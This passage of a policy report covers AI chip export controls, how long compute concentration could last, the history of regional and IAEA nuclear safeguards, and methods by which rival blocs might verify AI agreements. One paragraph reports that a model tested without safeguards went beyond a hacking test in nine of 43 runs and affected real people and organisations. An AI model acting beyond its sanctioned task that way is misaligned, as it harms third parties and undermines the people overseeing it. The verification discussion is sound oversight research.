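| Supply | Refuse chips or chipmaking machines, or attach conditions to their use | Nvidia chips provide over 60% of AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's much of the rest |

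The five owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimated their holdings from chip sales, company disclosures and the work of outside analysts. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips because most frontier developers rent them.

Three governments each hold some authority over the computing power of Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. Its data centres are in Malaysia, and within two years it spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Malaysia controls the land and electricity for the data centres, Singapore can regulate the company, and the United States decides whether Nvidia may sell it more chips. Singapore and Malaysia are both in ASEAN, and Singapore also belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group.

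Suppose a Chinese lab rented the site to train a model. (Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.) Beijing would have authority over the developer, and the EU could act if anyone offered the model in Europe. Malaysian officials would be best placed to notice a large training run, but they might not know whose it was. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Officials could learn the size of a site from that information, but not what its customers were training.

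### How the United States uses its control of supply

American export controls also cover some goods made by foreign companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon and does not ship them to China, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Under the US government's foreign direct product rules, goods produced abroad with American technology can need an American export licence. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended these rules to more chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*.

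The German company Bosch, for example, exported about $72 million of sensors and automotive software to Huawei and its affiliates from outside the United States without the licence that American law required. In June 2026 Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

Pax Silica is the cooperative side of the same policy. The United States launched the declaration in December 2025, and it had 24 signatories by September 2026. Signing it does not exempt a country from American controls. Singapore had signed, but in November 2026 a new Commerce Department rule singled out Singapore and four other countries.

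BIS released that rule on 16 November to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Since October 2023 companies headquartered in China had been unable to buy the most advanced American chips, even for use abroad, but they appeared free to rent time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models.

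The rule's main provision applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. An H100's TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for Horinger, a cluster that size would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold.

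The limit applies to linked data centres together and to access through intermediaries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It can also apply to chips a foreign company installed before the rule existed, if that company later rents them to Chinese customers. Suppliers must keep records of how data centres check their customers, and should treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

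A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one, and the provision is likely to put more of the region's compute under American ownership.

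The list of five also includes members of different blocs. Indonesia and Brazil are founding members of WAICO, while Singapore is in Pax Silica. The United States chose them because of the risk that chips would leak to China, and their memberships did not keep them off the list.

The rule's legal basis could be a weakness. BIS had earlier advised companies that its export regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). ChinaTalk considers the rule a strong tool but doubts that the Commerce Department will use it, because a week later Trump pressed Nvidia to reinstate a chief executive who had resigned during a scandal over chip diversion. It also notes that the rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United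 States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia.

Washington also uses its control of supply to make deals. Since January 2026 it has considered licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. According to the Federal Register (2026), exporters must show, among other things, that China and Macau will receive no more than half the volume shipped to American users and that the buyer will screen out unauthorised remote users. In July the United States let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies receive advanced chips without a licence. BIS cited the country's military support and noted its promise to match investments at home with investments in American data centres.

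These conditions protect American supply, security and investment. As BIS summarizes them, none requires the customer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or report an escaped AI agent. So far the United States has used its chip export controls, its strongest instrument, mainly to stay ahead of China. It could also make testing and reporting a condition of export, and those requirements would have more force than most current voluntary commitments.

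### Regulating sales but not training

A region without frontier developers has to rely on access to its market to influence how models are trained. The EU already asks developers how they trained the models they sell in Europe, but its leverage is limited by how much they expect to earn there. Suppose a developer expects to earn $100 million from a model, $20 million of it in Europe. It would accept a European condition on training that would cost it $15 million to meet. If the condition cost $30 million, the developer would do better to leave Europe and train the model as it liked. Europe would have no commercial leverage over a model that the developer never planned to sell.

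Hosting data centres gives a government more direct power, because it can forbid training runs in its territory. But customers who rent chips can move the work elsewhere. If Malaysia required a safety licence for large training runs and its neighbours did not, Malaysia might lose the business without preventing any runs.

The EU is trying to gain more control over infrastructure. Its Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of "sovereignty", with stricter requirements for European ownership and location as the work becomes more sensitive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. This could keep government data out of foreign control, but Europe would still depend on foreign chips. A French campus due in 2028, one of the largest planned European sites in a 2025 list by Epoch AI, would hold close to 500,000 chips, which Epoch expected to come from Nvidia.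 The United States would therefore still control the supply of chips to a site under French jurisdiction.

### Few parties, each with a veto

One advantage of concentrated computing power is that an agreement to limit its use would need few signatories. Using Epoch's database of notable models, Poleg found that the United States and China now account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. A limit on the largest training runs could therefore start with those two governments, whereas a treaty on carbon emissions or landmines needs far more members to cover most of the problem.

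The United States or China can also prevent an agreement from working by staying out. Without the United States, the rules would not cover most of the world's AI compute. An agreement that lacked only China could cover about 90% of world compute and still miss labs close to the frontier. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about 6.5 months, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much training compute (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). The institute would expect the gap to be about twice as long without distillation, the training of a model on a stronger one's outputs.

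A country's veto depends less on its share of world compute than on whether it has enough to build a dangerous model. By that test, China has a veto now, and a few other countries could gain one as their data centres grow. This veto does not come from a charter, unlike that of the UN Security Council's permanent members, and it carries no duty to take part in decisions.

### How long the concentration could last

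The American lead in hardware looks secure for several years. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The 2028 figure follows because Epoch AI forecasts that Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and will get about nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, for a combined advantage of about 99 times.

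China partly offsets this concentration by renting and importing chips. The Institute for Progress forecast that China's total compute would grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it on American-designed chips, as ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reported. About 2.8 million of the 2027 total would be in foreign clouds. If the November rule cut off all of that, China would still have about 6 million, so its compute would grow more slowly but not shrink.

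China also has a growing reason to do without American suppliers. Its regulators have told new data centres that receive state money to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed. Chinese chips now run popular models for users and are beginning to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. In December 2026 the Chinese lab DeepSeek said that Huawei chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. Running a model for users is easier than training one at the frontier, so this does not close the gap, but a ban on American chips would no longer shut such a service down.

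Falling costs threaten the concentration of computing power more than Chinese factories do. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the compute needed for training fell as quickly, a capability that required all of Colossus 2 to train one year would require about 8% of it the next, close to Horinger's present size. After three years, the compute required would have fallen about 2,200-fold (13 × 13 × 13). Colossus 2 has roughly 1,500 times the compute that the November rule lets a Chinese company rent without a licence, so the training would by then fit under that limit.

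That calculation probably overstates the speed. Epoch's estimate is of the cost of using a model, and part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and from companies learning to run models more efficiently. Training costs may fall more slowly. But even at a tenfold fall every two years, a capability that first required the largest site in the world would require only one the size of Horinger in under two and a half years.

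How the concentration of computing power affects oversight depends on what governments want to control. If they want to oversee whichever models are most advanced, concentration can last as long as the American hardware lead, because the leading developers will keep using the largest sites. If they want to keep a particular dangerous capability out of most people's hands, controlling compute only delays its spread.

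Open-weight models can shorten that delay. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so a user in any bloc can run them without paying for the training or asking the developer's government. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and published the weights soon after. Heffernan reports that Chinese models have often led the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and credits their low prices as well as their open weights. A joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 well behind the latest American models in cyber capabilities. The open models now spreading across blocs are therefore not the most dangerous, but a lag of months gives governments little time to prepare for what the next ones can do.

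Controlling chips helps little once a model's weights are public, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The United States has also dropped a licence requirement for exporting the weights of some advanced models. The requirement was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and the November rule repealed, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United States and China could still agree between themselves on how developers train the largest models, but they would need the help of every country with a modest data centre to restrict who runs an older one.

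## How did regional nuclear inspectorates work alongside a global one?

Regional inspectors in Europe and South America keep accounts of their members' nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks those accounts and reaches its own conclusion about whether anyone has diverted material to weapons. This arrangement was hardest to establish in Europe, where outsiders suspected that a group of allies would be too lenient in inspecting itself. Regional security bodies seldom had such a routine relationship with the UN.

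The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it to make bombs. The peaceful technology is closely tied to the production of weapons material, as stated in the agency's rules from the 1960s, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). IAEA safeguards work much like bookkeeping. Operators divide their plants into areas and record all the nuclear material that enters or leaves each one. If a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 200 and ships 190, its books should show 510. If the staff then measure everything on site and find 509, one kilogram is unaccounted for. Inspectors repeat some of the measurements and judge whether ordinary measuring error could explain the gap. Between visits, seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone has moved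 material.

### Could Europeans inspect themselves?

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, also dates from 1957. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg gave Euratom its own inspectors, the power to punish violations and legal ownership of the fissile material in their civil programmes. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in the 1960s, western Europe already had an inspectorate.

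The first American draft of the Nonproliferation Treaty, in 1965, called for safeguards by the IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards", which could have allowed Euratom to carry out inspections alone. Hughes (1967), in *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty*, reported to his superiors in Washington that the Soviets wanted the treaty to name only the IAEA. Their main concern was West Germany, which under Euratom would be inspected by an organisation that it and its allies ran. According to the IAEA, Moscow was willing to open its own allies to IAEA inspection if West Germany accepted the same.

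West Germany and Italy objected to IAEA inspectors, some of whom might be Soviet citizens. Bunn (2006), one of the American negotiators, adds in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* that both countries had doubts about giving up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday. Willy Brandt, the West German foreign minister, also complained that because France already had nuclear weapons, the treaty would leave it under Euratom's controls alone, while Germany would face "double controls". He told the Americans that this would strain the European Community.

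Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US arms control agency, suggested treating Euratom like a company's own bookkeepers and the IAEA like its outside accountants. Euratom's inspectors would do the basic work, and the IAEA would periodically check that they did it properly. European experts could not agree on the idea, and in August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical draft treaties with the safeguards article left blank.

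Bunn and a Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, had meanwhile discussed the problem on walks in the mountains near Geneva. Timerbaev proposed that countries could accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states", which would let Euratom's members negotiate as a group without the treaty naming Euratom. Neither delegation had authority to change its position, so the Americans reported the text to Washington as a Soviet draft, and the Soviets reported it to Moscow as an American one. A declassified history by the U.S. Department of State (2018), which relies heavily on such cables, calls what seems to be this text a "Soviet compromise".

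The delegations had used this kind of deniability before. According to Timerbaev's *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), the US government told its negotiator in 1966 to explore wording on weapons transfers "on a personal basis", so that the wording would bind neither government.

### The wording of Article III

The Soviet-labelled text of September 1967 still obliged each non-nuclear state to "accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards". The Americans told Euratom that its members could negotiate collectively under this text, a position Schaetzel (1967) explained to a European commissioner in *Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The Europeans wanted more certainty, and in October the five non-nuclear members set out their conditions: safeguards should follow nuclear materials rather than facilities, Euratom and the IAEA should make an agreement, and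 the IAEA should verify Euratom's system instead of replacing it. They also wanted fuel supplies to continue during the talks and no deadline that would weaken their bargaining position.

In November the Americans proposed a small but important change: states would accept safeguards "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated and concluded with" the IAEA. The Europeans could then negotiate their arrangement, under a treaty that gave the Soviets the requirement that the IAEA approve it.

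The Soviets still feared that the agreement might prove empty. In January 1968 Fisher told them that any agreement must enable the IAEA to give assurance that no diversion was taking place, and that there would be no "self-inspection". He also made clear that Euratom would survive. The Soviet negotiator replied that his government had always wanted a single system but would not object to independent ones continuing. On 18 January the two governments submitted a complete treaty, with the American wording in Article III.

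Article III postponed the hardest decisions, including how many inspections the IAEA would carry out and what its inspectors could see. Its timetable for concluding safeguards agreements bound only states that had ratified the treaty. The five European governments signed but held back ratification while the IAEA worked out its standard terms. As Bunn points out, this gave them considerable leverage, because they could stay out if they disliked the result.

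### Who verifies what in Europe

Seven non-nuclear members of Euratom, including the newcomers Denmark and Ireland, signed an agreement with Euratom and the IAEA in April 1973, and it took effect in 1977. The agreement (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark*, 1973) requires the IAEA to verify the findings of Euratom's system, partly through its own measurements and observations. The IAEA must consider how effective that system is when deciding how much to inspect.

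Operators report to Euratom, which keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA monthly updates. The two organisations examine plant designs together. Euratom also tells the IAEA in advance what its inspectors will check at a site, so the IAEA can decide by statistical sampling which inspections to attend. Under the original terms, IAEA inspectors were to observe Euratom's inspections whenever this was enough for their purposes, and could do additional checks if an urgent and unforeseen need arose.

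The agreement also addressed European fears of espionage. Euratom could object to a particular IAEA inspector, and the IAEA would then have to propose another. IAEA staff could study especially sensitive designs on Euratom's premises instead of receiving copies.

In practice the two inspectorates often did the same work side by side. In April 1992 they agreed on a New Partnership Approach to reduce this. One inspector would carry out any task that did not need two, and the organisations would share instruments and laboratories and train staff together. The IAEA could then send fewer inspectors to Europe while keeping the right to draw its own conclusions.

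Euratom and the IAEA also check different things. Euratom checks that operators use material for its declared purpose, in nuclear-armed France as well as in Germany. Under the 1973 agreement, the IAEA must verify that the members without nuclear weapons have not diverted material to nuclear explosives. The European Commission, which runs Euratom's safeguards, can therefore report that members have followed Euratom's rules, but this does not establish whether they have complied with the NPT.

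Accounts of declared material do not reveal undeclared plants. The IAEA learned this in Iraq, where inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War. According to the IAEA's list, thirteen EU countries and Euratom later accepted an additional protocol that gives the agency more information and wider access. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974* (2025) now requires operators to supply site descriptions and programmes of planned activities as well as accounts.

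### How two rivals came to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil competed for influence in South America, and each built a nuclear programme that worried the other. Oliveira (2014) explains that both thought they would have to develop the technology independently or go without it. Military governments ran both countries for much of the 1970s and kept parts of the work secret. Neither joined the NPT. In 1967, Brazil's delegate in Geneva had called the draft treaty "discriminatory" because it put obligations on states without nuclear weapons while leaving the nuclear powers free to enlarge their arsenals.

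Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved well before any inspections began. The two governments settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. Their presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, then visited enrichment plants that each country had built in secret. In November 1990 their successors announced a common accounting system, the start of reciprocal inspections and talks with the IAEA, according to a timeline by Nuclear Engineering International.

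In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina renounced all nuclear explosives and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to check that they kept the promise. The inspections followed the reconciliation rather than causing it. They gave each government regular evidence about its neighbour's nuclear activities, and a later government could not easily stop them without causing alarm.

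ABACC is governed by a commission with two members each from Argentina and Brazil. Its secretariat has six Argentines and six Brazilians, and the two most senior officials exchange roles every year. Each country's inspectors inspect only the other country's facilities. The inspectors are mostly specialists from the two nuclear industries whom ABACC calls up for particular missions. At the end of 2024, its list had 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines.

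ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives these figures for the year:

| | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
| Of these, unannounced | 2 | 15 |
| Separate visits to verify plant designs | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |

Brazil had half as many facilities as Argentina but took up 71% of the inspectors' time. One reason was that inspectors had to be at the Angra 2 power plant almost continuously from April to September while spent fuel was moved into dry storage. Brazil also had three of the five enrichment plants under ABACC's safeguards.

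ABACC reports that it carried out 119 inspections in 2025 and now safeguards 4,780 "significant quantities" of nuclear material. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Much of the material under ABACC's safeguards would need enrichment or reprocessing before it could be used in a bomb.

### The four-party agreement

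Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a joint agreement in December 1991, and it entered into force in March 1994. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), follows the European agreement closely. Both divide the work in much the same way:

| Task | Regional inspectorate | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
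| Accounts | Collects operators' reports and keeps central accounts | Receives monthly updates and checks them |
| Plant designs | Collects the information and helps examine it | Helps examine it and verifies it on site |
| Inspections | Inspects under the regional treaty | Coordinates its visits and makes its own measurements |
| Conclusion | Whether members kept the regional treaty | Whether it can verify that no material went to nuclear explosives |

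Each region has a liaison committee that deals with problems and must meet at least once a year. In Europe it consists of Euratom and the IAEA, while in South America the two governments sit on it alongside the regional inspectorate and the IAEA. The South American committee most recently met in Rio de Janeiro in November 2026.

Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The IAEA accepted the four-party agreement as meeting the safeguards requirements of both the NPT and the treaty that bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, so the two countries did not have to replace it. The regional arrangement had brought them under the IAEA's full safeguards before they were willing to join the NPT.

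### Self-inspection, cost and unequal treatment

ABACC's crossed inspections make it harder for one country to cheat, since the inspectors come from the neighbour with the most to lose. They offer little protection if the two governments cheat together. ABACC says that people who work in the nuclear industry inspect more effectively, which is plausible, but they may also sympathise with an operator that wants to protect its technology. ABACC found no evidence of a violation in 2024, but it would have reported the same result if it had missed one. Outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on the IAEA's checks.

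Those checks led to a dispute in 2004, when Brazil would not let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, saying it was protecting industrial secrets. After months of talks, the two sides agreed to give inspectors more access to the surrounding equipment while keeping much of the centrifuge design hidden. Inspectors can often establish how much uranium enters and leaves a plant without learning how its machines work, but they need enough access to be sure that no hidden pipe carries material elsewhere.

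Two inspectorates also cost more than one if both do the same job. Each organisation pays its own expenses, and coordination takes time. ABACC held 28 technical meetings with the IAEA in 2024, some of them with national authorities as well. The two organisations reduce the cost by sharing much of their monitoring equipment. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in Argentina and Brazil that year. In December 2025 ABACC trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA together on Brazil's enrichment plants.

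A single IAEA inspectorate might still have been cheaper, but cost comparisons usually rest on the assumption that the same states would have accepted it. In 1967, West Germany and Italy were not prepared to. For the Soviets, the expense of some duplication was minor compared with the benefit of getting IAEA inspectors into West Germany at all.

The NPT requires inspection only of states without nuclear weapons. Japan and Euratom's non-nuclear members complained that this unequal treatment would put their civil industries at a disadvantage. The United States and Britain responded by offering to open their peaceful facilities to the IAEA. The American offer became a formal agreement in 1980, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. These offers shared some of the burden of inspection but did not remove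 the inequality, since the nuclear powers could keep their weapons programmes outside the agreements.

Japan also objected to Euratom's position. It had no regional inspectorate and did not want stricter treatment than its European competitors, so it negotiated comparable terms for its national accounting system. The IAEA's standard agreement requires the agency to take account of any state's effective system, regional or national, which is the reply to charges of favouritism. Euratom got more detailed arrangements for cooperation, but states outside a regional body could also qualify for less inspection.

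Argentina and Brazil received a more debatable concession. Both had resisted the additional protocol, which helps the IAEA search for undeclared activities. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports, accepted the four-party agreement in place of the protocol when deciding who could buy sensitive technology. This was a political reward for a good record, but the agreement is not technically equivalent to the protocol, because ABACC's accounts and inspections deal mainly with declared material.

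Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine will test the arrangement further. The four-party agreement allows special procedures for nuclear material in naval reactors, where ordinary inspections could expose military secrets. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, expects ABACC to become more important as the project advances, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development*. Inspectors will need a way to confirm that the fuel stays in the naval programme even when they cannot visit the submarine freely.

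### What made regional inspection credible to outsiders

Most importantly, the IAEA did not have to accept a regional inspectorate's results without checking them. Both agreements provide for inspectors to take the IAEA's samples from the same randomly selected material as the regional inspectorate's, usually at the same time, so a disagreement between the two sets of results could not easily be explained by differences in what the inspectors had examined. The IAEA also receives reports of regional inspections that its staff did not attend.

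Shared methods helped too. Euratom, ABACC and the IAEA all measure nuclear material, and they agree in advance on sampling and verification procedures for each type of plant. A kilogram of plutonium is the same in any country, and an IAEA laboratory could repeat a measurement, so the Soviets could accept the result without sharing West Germany's politics or trusting its allies.

The IAEA keeps to the reduced number of inspections agreed for a plant only while the regional body supplies accurate information, sends its reports and carries out its own inspections. If the IAEA thinks these conditions are no longer met, the liaison committee must meet as soon as possible and can propose a new division of the work. A regional inspectorate that became lax would therefore risk losing the lighter IAEA inspection that its members had wanted.

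Foreign suppliers also influenced regional inspections. The United States supplied nuclear fuel to western Europe through Euratom on condition that the Commission applied safeguards, so Euratom already faced outside demands for safeguards before the NPT existed. Argentina and Brazil had a similar incentive, since foreign suppliers wanted credible inspections before selling them sensitive technology.

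The IAEA can act without proving that a state has built a bomb. Its governing board can demand urgent action from a state or from Euratom. The board can also report the matter to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot verify that all the material remains in peaceful use. A region that repeatedly rejected IAEA inspectors would also have to answer to the board, where the region's states would be a minority.

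## Can rival blocs check each other's AI development?

Rival blocs could probably count the AI chips at each other's large sites. To check what those chips are doing, they would need equipment that engineers are still developing. Establishing that a model is safe is harder still, and even evaluators invited by the developer cannot yet do so with confidence. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore have to begin with things inspectors can count, such as chips.

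Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that technical checks would let the two countries slow down together without naively trusting each other. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, considers verification especially valuable where trust is still developing. Much depends on what else inspectors would learn, since a check that revealed a bloc's best methods could harm that bloc more than the agreement helped it.

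### What inspectors might have to find out

Under an agreement, inspectors could check how much computing power exists and where, what its owners use it for, what the resulting models can do, or whether developers followed their safety procedures. Each of these is harder to check when the inspector comes from a rival bloc. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, covers all of them except safety procedures.

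Compute is the easiest part of AI development to check, because chips are physical objects. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors would need to visit the data centres a country declares and also find evidence that it has no others. A rival has more reason than an ally to doubt the declaration. The country also has more reason to be vague with a rival, which could use a complete list to choose targets for the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues described.

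A data center looks much the same whatever it is computing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. To tell them apart, an inspector has to learn something about the code and data, which is information a competing lab would want.

Testers need access to a model, often with its protections removed, to measure what it can do. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had a version without the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models, and that they left its internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model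 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Britain is an American ally, and both sides published their findings. If a Chinese institute ran the same test, it would have an American model that could be used for hacking, without those safeguards, and officials could easily mistake an accident for an attack.

Safety procedures leave the least physical trace. Inspectors might ask whether a company tested a model before its own staff began using it, or whether anyone read the alerts from its monitoring system. The evidence is in internal documents and employees' memories, so inspectors have to judge how candid people are, which is already difficult and becomes harder when their governments are rivals. Many American safety procedures are also voluntary, so the US government would have to make them binding at home before it could promise China that companies would follow them.

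### Why a large training run is hard to hide

Training at the frontier takes a great many chips. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, a developer that wants to finish in 100 days needs

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 86,400 × 100) ≈ 29,000 chips

A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, needs about 2,900.

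Computing power equal to 29,000 H100s would need about 100 megawatts at the efficiency of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, or about 40 with Nvidia's latest chips. A site of that size, like Horinger, has power and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The smaller run would need only 4 to 10 megawatts, as many ordinary data centres do. Satellite photographs could therefore support a limit at California's threshold much better than one at the EU's.

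Counting the chips used in training runs does not reveal what people do with finished models, which need far fewer chips to run and can run in another building or country. Shavit adds that people can copy a model undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. A perfect register of large training runs would have given no warning of the July attack on Hugging Face.

Baker and colleagues consider only AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, because checking anything smaller could mean intruding on small computer clusters and even people's home computers. They acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when someone runs it on a small scale.

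### The main methods

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts the possible checks by the cooperation they require. A government can do some alone, while others need the consent of the suspected state or rules about advanced hardware. Methods that need less cooperation are generally closer to ready for use, but they reveal less.

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | What it exposes |
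|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead imagery | Large sites and their approximate power use | In use | Little that a rival could not already see |
| Chip register | Who owns the chips and where they are | Feasible for new chips, difficult for those already sold | The size and location of a country's compute |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are present and unaltered | Other industries already have on-site inspection | Layout, equipment and security arrangements |
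| Workload records | What a chip computed | Research stage | Data, methods and models, unless the system keeps them hidden |
| Secure hardware | Whether the records are genuine | Some features exist, but not versions that could withstand a hostile state | Possibly everything, if one side has hidden a back door |
| Protected insiders | Secret projects and skipped safety procedures | Could begin soon | Whatever employees know, unless rules limit what they may report |

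Governments can collect overhead imagery without a rival's permission, but it shows only the outside of a building, so Baker and colleagues treat it as a supplement to other methods. Intelligence agencies can add intercepted messages and human sources, but third parties can't easily check their findings. Governments also remember that in 2003 the United States showed the UN Security Council intelligence about Iraqi weapons that turned out to be wrong.

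A register of AI chips would start at the factories, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that key companies in the supply chain should register theirs with a central verifier. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so a few sites would cover most of the world's new supply, but China would also have to open the factories that serve Huawei to the verifier. Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Even Epoch AI's lower estimate of the chips smuggled into China, 290,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough for ten simultaneous training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

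Inside a data centre, inspectors could compare serial numbers with the register and look for signs of tampering. Scher and Thiergart also propose that inspectors install cameras to confirm that nobody adds, removes or modifies chips. Shavit offers an alternative for governments that do not want foreign inspectors on site. The owner could remove sensitive parts, such as data storage, and send the selected servers to a neutral place for inspection.

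Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a country owns a million chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them, or 2.9%, for a forbidden training run, and each chip used keeps a record of the run. An inspector who examines one chip at random has a 97.1% chance of missing the run. After 79 randomly chosen chips, the chance of missing it falls to 0.971<sup>79</sup>, or just under 10%.

Shavit estimated how many inspectors a world inspectorate would need to detect a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, among ten million chips three times as fast as an H100. The inspectorate would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. But the estimate assumes that chips keep trustworthy records of their work, and creating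 those records is much harder than hiring inspectors.

### How a chip could keep a record of its work

During training, each chip's memory holds some of the model's constantly changing parameters. Under Shavit's proposal, software built into the chip would save a copy of them at random moments and compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. The company would keep the copy, and the inspectors would receive only the hash, from which they could not reconstruct the parameters.

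The company would also keep a full record of how it trained the model, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions. Inspectors could later pick a hash and ask the company to show that the declared training produces the parameters matching that hash. If the record is accurate, repeating part of the training should give almost the same result. The inspectors could then find out how much compute the run used, what kinds of data went into it and how the model scored on agreed tests.

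Several parts of this scheme need more research. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors could repeat only samples of it, and repeated runs do not match exactly. The company would not want inspectors to see its data or parameters. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the analysis on small "trusted clusters", computers that both sides can physically secure. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish it from training. Some chips would have to be exempt at first, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest.

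The records are also only as reliable as the hardware that makes them. Manufacturers already build security features into some chips, such as a check that the chip is running approved software, but a rival would also have to trust the chip's maker. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing. American officials would be just as suspicious of records from a Huawei chip.

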